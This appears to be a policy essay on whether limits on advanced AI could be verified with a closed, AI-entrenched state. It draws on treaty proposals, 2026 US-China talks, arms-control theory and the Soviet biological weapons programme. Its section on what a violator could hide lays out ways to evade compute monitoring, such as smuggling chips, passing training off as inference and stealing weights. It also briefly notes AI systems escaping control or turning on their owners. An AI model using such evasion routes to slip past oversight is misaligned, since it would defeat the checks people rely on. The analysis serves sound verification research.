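# Verifying AI agreements with a closed, AI-entrenched state

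## What would have to be verified, and what is a closed, AI-entrenched state?

In arms control, verification is the process of judging whether a party is keeping an agreement. It includes monitoring, which is the collection of evidence, and deciding what the evidence shows. The United States and the Soviet Union developed methods for both during decades of limiting nuclear weapons, and researchers now ask whether similar methods could support limits on advanced artificial intelligence. Their proposals rely on inspectors who can enter buildings, companies that keep honest records and employees who report what they see. Most of these safeguards would be in doubt under a government that shut out inspectors, wrote the records itself and had little need for employees.

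### The closed, AI-entrenched state

A state is closed and AI-entrenched when it meets three conditions. First, it restricts outside access and free reporting, so that foreigners see little and citizens who know something cannot safely publish it. Second, it uses AI for surveillance, administration and force so extensively that it no longer depends on the cooperation of many people. Third, nobody inside or outside the state has good reason to expect it to end.

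Ordinary autocracies also restrict access, but they still depend on their own people. The Soviet Union needed millions of informers, clerks, engineers and soldiers, any of whom might stall, defect or refuse an order. This dependence helps outsiders, because the people a regime needs also know what it is doing. Each time software replaces an official, outsiders lose a possible witness and the regime has one fewer person who could disobey it.

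AI is better suited to entrenching a regime than earlier strategic technologies were. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, compared it with nuclear weapons in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He argued that a president cannot do much to domestic opponents with a nuclear arsenal, but that superintelligence (AI that outdoes people at every mental task) would work very well in a struggle for power at home. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists AI-driven surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the routes to an extreme concentration of power. It ranks that outcome below human extinction because humanity could probably survive it.

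No present state fully fits the description. China censors its press, limits foreign reporting and uses AI widely in policing, but its government still depends on a very large number of officials, police officers and engineers, and its AI companies publish papers and release models that anyone can download. The Soviet Union left the best record of a closed state cheating on an arms agreement, but it had almost no AI. Applying findings about either country to the hypothetical regime therefore requires further argument.

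An autocracy that stays within its own borders is a disaster for its subjects but leaves the rest of the world free. It becomes a problem for other countries if advanced AI carries a danger that crosses borders, such as a system that escapes its makers' control. Every capable country then has to hold back, which puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China paused together without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Each government's restraint therefore depends on evidence that the others are holding back too. A closed regime has trouble supplying that evidence even when it is sincere, because outsiders can't tell its honest promises from false ones.

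Such a regime might still want a deal. Kokotajlo points out that AI systems might well turn on their owners, which nuclear weapons almost never do. A ruler whose police and army run on AI has more to lose from that than most rulers.

### Chips, training and inference

Developers build today's leading AI models by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, an automated process repeatedly adjusts the weights until the program does well on its tasks. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips installed by the thousand in data centres. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power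 of a single Nvidia H100.

The total arithmetic in a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at a precision common in training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

People who design AI agreements are drawn to compute because it is the most physical part of AI. Scher and colleagues explain that the chips are expensive and specialised, a frontier model needs thousands of them, and their supply chain is concentrated. Algorithms have none of these properties. Better training methods get more capability from the same number of operations, so a limit set in FLOP becomes less restrictive over time unless someone lowers it or slows the research.

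The language for checking such limits comes from older treaties. National technical means are the satellites, signals interception and other sensors that a state runs without the other side's help. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors examine a facility with the host's consent. Declared compute means the chips that a state has reported under an agreement, and undeclared compute is the rest. A covert project is AI development that a party hides from the others. The others want timely detection, which means finding a violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit.

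### A ladder of agreements

"Limits on AI" can mean anything from a telephone hotline to a worldwide ban, and the amount of checking required grows quickly as the limits become stricter.

| Agreement | What each party promises | What the others would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | To warn the others when a model causes, or nearly causes, serious harm | That silence means nothing happened |
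| Declarations | To report every training run above a stated size | That no large run is missing from the list |
| Caps | To keep training runs, or total compute, below a limit | What every sizeable group of chips is doing |
| A halt | To stop making more capable models | The same, plus research that could raise capability with few chips |

If a rival fails to send a required incident notice, the other government is not much worse off than before the deal, but if that government stops training while the rival secretly continues, it may lose its position for good. Declarations are a modest measure on their own, but they give monitors a written claim to test. A satellite image or a defector's account is far more useful when it contradicts something the state has signed.

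### Two worked-out proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence, drafted a treaty for the strictest kind of agreement. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council. Using example thresholds, the treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, well below what leading companies already use to train one model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones could go ahead freely. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about half a million dollars' worth of chips at 2025 prices, outside a monitored facility.

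The figures are reasonably consistent. At the rate given above, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored group of legal size could therefore cross the lower threshold in under a month, but it would have to run for years to break the ban. Linking many such groups could speed this up, which is one reason the draft also calls for tracking chips from the factory onward.

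To find existing chips, the coalition would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power-consumption readings, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that could replace some visits. The draft also restricts research, with exceptions for safe and narrow uses such as self-driving cars. It allows only approved methods in medium-sized runs, so that an unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would itself be evidence of forbidden research.

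Scher and colleagues believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they say that advances in AI would weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. They also assume the access just described. They think robust checks on chip use would probably require resident inspectors, at least in the early years, so a state that refused to admit them would probably prevent such checks.

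"AI 2040: Plan A", the other proposal, appeared in July 2026. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, presents it as a recommendation in the form of a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo summarised the plan in four principles: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread the technology widely, and keep the arrangement reversible. For reversibility, the plan calls for destroying the data centres built under the deal if it collapses, because a renewed race after years of building would otherwise start with ten or a hundred times more compute.

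Plan A lets AI improve slowly and publicly until it reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, then pauses there. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare, the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. Estimating how much compute a determined state could hide requires separate analysis. The team gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance.

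MIRI's draft would require a closed state to let inspectors in, while Plan A would require it to publish information about its AI development, including how developers train their models and what values they put into them. Plan A would keep customers' conversations with a model private, so a regime might be able to hide whom its surveillance system was watching, but not how it had trained that system if the system came out of a frontier research programme. A regime that accepted those terms would no longer be closed in the respect that matters most here, which makes Plan A easier to verify than MIRI's halt but probably harder for such a regime to sign.

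### What a violator could hide

Chips are the simplest thing to hide. A state could smuggle them, make them domestically and under-report the output, or move them out of a declared building before the count.

The state could also declare every chip truthfully and lie about the work they do. From outside, a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves millions of users, since both are large buildings that draw a lot of power. The MIRI draft therefore makes distinguishing training from inference the starting point of chip monitoring. The two overlap, however, because some modern training consists largely of having a model produce answers, which is inference, and then adjusting the model according to how good they were.

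Research is harder to see than either. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that regulating giant data centres does nothing about a learning algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. A second reader asked what would hold the deal together if Washington and Beijing both knew of such an algorithm and could each run it in secret. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that most such progress (one put it at roughly 90%) depends on large-scale compute anyway. If that figure is about right, controlling chips also controls most research, with some delay, but if it is badly wrong, a halt that only counts chips fails. Because of this possibility, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research directly. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to do it, which they find somewhat reassuring. Inspectors could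 interview a group of that size, though in a closed state these are the people the government would watch most closely.

Verification would also have to cover models that somebody else trained. A finished model is a set of files, so a thief who copies the weights gets the result of an enormous training run without performing one. A cheaper method is to train a new model on an existing model's answers, which transfers part of that model's ability. Checking a cap on training or counting training chips would not reveal a stolen model, and the thief would need only enough chips to run it.

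### Where diplomacy stands

Diplomacy has so far produced only the least demanding kind of agreement. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, it was still not publicly clear who would staff the channel or what should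 follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The governments planned the next round for November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said beforehand that the dialogue would cover ways of testing models as well as the alert channel. The dialogue carried no commitment to slow development. On the Chinese side, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"), by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, set out an agenda of shared risk grades, rules for incident notices and wider participation. It also proposed consequences for a party that fails to give notice, but no method for discovering the failure.

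Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise would be hard to check even in an open country, since the same system can run with or without an officer approving its output.

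It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the session as scheduled for November, and no public account of a separate meeting had appeared by early December. Neither government has publicly accepted inspections, declarations of training runs or any other form of verification. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still unsettled.

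## When do rival states accept inspection, and how much certainty is enough?

The absence of inspections from the US-China talks is unsurprising, because governments seldom agree to limit arms at all, even though limits would save both sides money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain this, because a state that wants to prove its restraint can let the other side inspect its territory. They ask why states so often decline to do so, even when they have no banned weapons to hide.

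### What access gives away

States may reject inspection because it can reveal more than whether they are complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no prohibited missiles may also learn how to attack it. A workable deal therefore has to give the monitoring state a good enough chance of catching violations to deter cheating, without revealing so much that attacking or out-arming the other side becomes more attractive than keeping the deal.

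In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm and another watches it. In each period the first state may pay a cost *k* to try for a new weapon, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the watcher notices it with probability τ. A deal creates a surplus *S*, which is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the watcher can use that surplus to reward compliance. Let *G* be the value of having the new weapon minus the value of the punishment for cheating. The first state then keeps the deal only if

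δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

where δ, a number slightly below one, discounts the future. The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. Take invented values of *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, and ignore discounting. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the watcher must notice 44% of failed attempts to deter cheating. If the chance is 15%, the watcher must notice 76%. A technology that a state can develop quickly thus needs much closer watching.

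Sometimes satellites and spies can detect cheating on their own, and the two states can make a deal without any access. Otherwise the monitored state has to grant access, but it can safely grant only so much. Past that limit, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the access needed to deter cheating stays within the limit. In the model, if access revealed nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however decisive the weapon. So the power of advanced AI does not by itself rule out an agreement, but the risk of exposing other secrets in the same buildings might.

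The historical cases fit this trade-off fairly well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in places where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two countries settled on narrower inspections in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman picked their cases for variety, not at random, so the cases show that the trade-off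 is common but not that it explains every failure.

### Silos, fermenters and data centres

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 arms technologies by distinguishability (how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use) and integration (how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology). Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology with low distinguishability. If the technology is also highly integrated, a close look risks exposing more of the host's other secrets.

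| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites could check limits | Warships: intelligence services could check limits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: states accepted intrusive inspection | Modern biotechnology: no working verification |

Missile silos are the easiest case because a silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian purpose. Rockets were once harder to classify. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 after Moscow rejected inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become visibly different, so Washington stopped asking for inspections. Satellites, by contrast, took on so many military and commercial jobs in the 1970s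 that the superpowers could no longer find a way to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons.

A fermenter is at the opposite extreme, since the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain many legitimate trade secrets. The Soviet Union used this ambiguity to hide its biological weapons programme. States banned such weapons in 1972 but never agreed on a standing system for checking compliance.

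Vaynman and Volpe group AI with biotechnology and predict that attempts to control it will fail. They suggest regulating how states use AI, because other states can observe the effects, but they admit that any response would then come only after the damage. Their evidence on AI is indirect. Their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it contains no AI chips, and their prediction is about military AI systems whose purpose is hidden in their code. A data centre is much easier to find than code, and easier to find than a fermenter. Its purpose is harder to establish than a silo's and about as hard to establish as a fermenter's.

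*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the nuclear record. It argues that preparation would reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips to levels that nuclear arms control managed successfully. But that preparation includes affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information, and even these depend on inspectors being able to get in.

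Negotiators could also write a blunter rule that applies whatever the equipment is for. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motorised vehicles, including civilian ones, so nobody would have had to distinguish military from civilian production. The cost to the economy would have been enormous. Similarly, under MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, any larger hidden group of chips would be a violation regardless of its use.

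### Inspecting the machines that run the police

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be especially severe in closed states and at sites that protect the regime from its own people. Their clearest example is Iraq in the 1990s. UN inspectors could confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction only by entering his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and questioning the Special Security Office, which had concealed Iraq's programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

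A closed, AI-entrenched state's data centres would be the equivalent of both the palaces and the security office. An inspector who learned which machines ran the surveillance network, where their power came from and how much spare capacity they had would know a good deal about how to disable it. No saboteur could have disabled the Soviet Union's millions of informers in one night, but as a regime replaces more people with machines, a plan of those machines becomes more valuable to its enemies. Even a log of chip use might reveal unrest, since police systems would probably be used most heavily then.

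This makes refusal likely, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is certain. In Coe and Vaynman's model, how much access a state can safely allow depends on what the inspecting state could gain by breaking the deal. Saddam faced a superpower that wanted to remove him and had the means to do it. A regime with nuclear weapons would have less to fear from a foreign government knowing where its data centres were, because bombing them could bring retaliation. But nuclear weapons are much less useful against covert sabotage, which would be the greatest worry for a regime that relied on AI to stay in power.

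The regime could also move its police and military systems into separate buildings and open only the rest. The nuclear deal between the United States and Iran similarly provided thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. The regime could use the closed buildings to cheat, and how much that matters depends on the compute limit. At the speeds given earlier, a police data centre with ten thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in about three days. If the parties instead capped training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, the same data centre would need about eight years to exceed the cap, leaving aside improvements in algorithms. An exemption that would wreck a near-total halt might therefore be tolerable under a looser cap, provided that outsiders could confirm the size of the exempt buildings.

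Rulers also sometimes change their minds about what they need to hide. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders decided that inspection would hardly change the balance of power, and that their generals opposed it mainly because it would expose waste and incompetence. A ruler who depends on a surveillance system probably values its secrets more than Soviet leaders valued hiding those failings. I expect such a regime to refuse resident inspectors in its security data centres under almost any terms, and to bargain over inspectors in its other data centres.

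### Three inspections or seven

The amount of access a state has to grant also depends on how much doubt the other side will tolerate, which no instrument can determine. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over this for years while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960, according to a chronology in TIME, they suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviets offered three. The Soviets withdrew their offer in 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send spies.

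Nikita Khrushchev renewed the offer after the Cuban missile crisis, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had said eight to ten, already a large reduction from the earlier American demand for twelve to twenty. The misunderstanding arose in informal conversations that Dean had held without an interpreter. In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven, but the Soviet Union stayed at two or three.

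Neither number came from science. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many visits they needed, and that Khrushchev often described anything above three as tantamount to spying. Suppose instruments left fifty tremors unexplained in a year, and one of them was a hidden test. Inspectors choosing among the tremors at random would have a 6% chance of visiting the test site with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven. A seismologist could improve those odds by identifying the most suspicious tremors, but could not say which odds were good enough.

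Kennedy tried to make inspections less burdensome for Moscow as well as fewer. He offered to accept reasonable security measures while inspectors travelled, and he conceded that a suspicious tremor might occur at a sensitive defence site, which he called "a real problem". Better instruments were also weakening the American case for inspections, as The Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, reported that March. But on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections altogether, according to the US State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The negotiators then dropped underground tests from the treaty and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where a ban needed no inspectors.

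Negotiators of an AI agreement could make the same choice and limit only activities that outsiders can observe. The proposed US-China alert system described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) would not require either side to open its facilities to inspectors.

### What counts as adequate

American officials later tried to set a general standard for how much verification was enough. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the physicist Allan Krass traced shifts in that standard to changes in military doctrine. In the 1960s and 1970s officials spoke of "adequate" verification, on the theory that a few extra weapons made little difference when both sides already had so many. Under Ronald Reagan they asked for "effective" verification, which Krass linked to a belief that even a small advantage was worth having.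 According to the book's foreword, disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all.

Krass concluded that the only standard that could keep a verification system working was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. People usually associate this standard with Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, but the idea had been in print for at least three years when he gave the Senate a similar definition during its 1988 review of the INF Treaty. Nitze's version also stated the purpose, which was to deny the violator any benefit.

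The standard tolerates small violations and makes a good response to violations as important as good sensors. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) likewise held that no agreement is 100% verifiable, and its questions included whether timely remedies could reverse the damage from a violation. In a paper for the arms-control project Deep Cuts, Edward Ifft called the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

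Applying the standard to AI requires judging which violations would be significant. One extra missile hardly matters to a country that faces a thousand, but one secret training run could matter enormously if it produced a system that no rival could match. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. Similarly, an agreement to declare large training runs could survive an undetected run, whereas an agreement to halt them might not. People who expect AI to advance gradually will therefore accept looser verification than people who expect a sudden, permanent lead, even if they agree about what the sensors can detect.

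### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better technology could make inspection harder for states to accept. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size and allow monitoring of it. An analyst with good AI tools could combine the monitoring records with satellite images, hiring patterns and power consumption to work out a laboratory's schedule, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. A rival could also store the records, so the monitored state would have to worry about what future tools might extract from them.

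Daley expects that state to respond by handing over less. The rival would then be less certain of compliance and would ask for more access, while domestic opponents of the deal would use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. More intrusive monitoring would revive the original fear of spying and restart the cycle. The domestic opponents might be senators in Washington, but in a closed state they would more likely be the security services, whose objections outsiders would not hear.

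Daley reasons from past cases rather than measuring the effect, and some of the history suggests the opposite. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeed after the 1964 freeze had failed. But satellites watch from outside, so neither side had to hand anything over. Daley's argument applies best to records and sensors that the host must provide, which most proposals for monitoring AI chips depend on. Better analysis would reduce both the access needed to catch a cheat and the access a host could safely grant, and nobody knows which would fall faster.

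Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. A monitoring system should reveal the answer to the agreed question and as little else as possible, and the inspected state should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. The INF factory sensor did something comparable for missiles. For AI, Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that such methods would work against a hostile state. They also cannot stop an intelligence agency from combining the permitted evidence with information from elsewhere.

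Daley would also have a jointly trusted panel test possible evasions in advance, so that opponents could not raise a new technical objection whenever agreement came close. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, longer than he thinks is available for AI. A closed regime would have particular trouble forming such a panel, because foreigners would have little reason to regard its experts as independent.

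Some researchers in China favour evidence of the kind Daley wants. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, and that developers should not be the only ones to hold the records.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, supports verification as a way to widen cooperation on risks that cross borders. The Safe AI Forum released it on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit. The researchers want to turn governments' goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and they discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They do not call any arrangement acceptable to both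 countries. Some of the mechanisms are much less mature than others, and the researchers say that finding practical, mutually acceptable ones will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry.

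## How did the Soviet Union hide a biological weapons programme?

The negotiators who banned biological weapons in 1972 avoided the quarrel over access by leaving inspections out of the treaty. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AI agreement with a closed state would also face a secretive government and a technology with many civilian uses.

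Historians know the programme mainly through people who worked in it. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the fullest account in 2012, drawing on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, noted that the papers on the original decision to start the programme remain secret. None of the officers who ran the programme has discussed it, except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

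### A ban without inspectors

Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators then deleted two provisions of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site verification. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

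The remaining ban depended on purpose. The convention forbids germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful uses. A laboratory may grow plague bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention provided for no inspectors, and even an inspector on site might have struggled to tell which purpose the bacteria served.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The evidence about Moscow's motive for signing is mixed, though the timing suggests that it wanted to benefit from other countries' restraint.

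Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but fully support one weapon. Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed called Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate.

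Some Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit had been superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that the American programme had ended, but may not have told their subordinates.

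American deception may have made the Soviet programme larger. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that a covert programme continued. The White House learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought it might have led to the huge growth of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews, the operation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements could be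 right if the false reports influenced how much anthrax Soviet planners wanted but not whether they would cheat.

The Soviet case therefore proves that a state can sign a ban while expanding the banned activity. It is weaker evidence that the state signed to get ahead of the United States, since some of those involved may have thought they were keeping up. The motive matters for AI agreements because better proof of American restraint might reassure an official who fears American cheating but would only encourage one who wants a lead. Better proof would also have done little to sway a Soviet scientist who wanted funding.

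### How the concealment worked

After a secret decree in 1973, the Soviet government set up an agency called Biopreparat in April 1974. Officially, it was a civilian organisation that made medicines. It came to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people, and it was only part of the programme. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* gives a total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff across the whole programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, as well as a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

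The civilian cover was convincing because much of it was true. By the late 1980s Biopreparat controlled the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines, and Western drug companies did business with it. An organisation of that kind would normally have fermenters, germ cultures and sealed laboratories, so a foreign analyst who correctly identified a Biopreparat building would have had no particular reason to worry about it.

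Production was even easier to disguise than research. Since the 1950s the Soviet Union had built civilian factories that could switch to making biological weapons in wartime, and it transferred some of these to Biopreparat in 1974. Leitenberg describes at least seven or eight "mobilization capacity" plants, which could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of receiving the order. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced an estimated 300 tonnes of anthrax spores in ten months. The Soviet Union did keep some stockpiles, but these plants didn't need to hold any weapons until the order came, so an inspector who searched only for stockpiles would have missed most of the country's capacity.

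The government also limited what each person in the programme knew. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the high-level decisions behind their work. They learned about Ferment, the secret effort to develop weapons against people, and Ekology, its counterpart for animals and crops, partly because military scientists talked while working or relaxing with them. Much of what historians know about the planning comes from those conversations.

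Soviet leaders also received unreliable information. Leitenberg found that military officials habitually lied to the Politburo and to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. Politburo papers, which refer to the programme as "Special Problems", prove that Gorbachev knew an illegal programme existed, but he may not have known everything it included. A leader who lacks that knowledge could not give a complete declaration even if he wanted to.

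### What Western intelligence suspected and missed

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. People do catch anthrax from meat, so the story was plausible, and foreign doctors could not examine the patients. After the Soviet collapse, American scientists who studied the city found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Contaminated meat could not explain that pattern, which the scientists could discover only with access to the city.

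The accident alerted Western governments but produced no concerted response, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later took part in the inspections, wrote that by the mid-1980s the United States and Britain had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence that pointed to an offensive programme. The US government made the accusation official in a report to Congress in January 1984.

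Western intelligence detected the programme but failed to establish its size and exact activities, or to convince its own leaders that the matter was urgent. According to Kelly, the information became credible enough for senior policymakers to act only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, likewise dates the discovery of the programme's full size to the defections of 1989 and 1992. The programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover.

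Nobody can say precisely how far the West underestimated the programme, because the public record is much clearer about what the defectors revealed than about what analysts had believed beforehand. The number of sites gives some sense of how large the error could have been, since an analyst who had found all five military facilities but none of the civilian ones would have known about less than a tenth of the sites.

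Secrecy also led to overestimates. Zilinskas writes that Soviet deception persuaded senior American officials that Moscow was far ahead in chemical weapons and likely to use them, although Soviet military doctrine seems to have given those weapons a minor role. Defectors' accounts also needed checking. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put biological warheads on intercontinental missiles. Without such missiles, its biological weapons could not have reached any part of the continental United States except Alaska.

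The United States made a formal accusation almost nine years after the treaty entered into force, and it took more than fourteen years for a defector to provide a convincing account. This failed the standard of timely detection, although the Soviet Union never used the weapons against the West.

### Visits on the host's terms

The Soviet Union did not comply even after there was proof of the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev repeatedly denied it existed. He was losing control of his country at the time, and Kelly thought the political turmoil made Western governments less willing to push hard.

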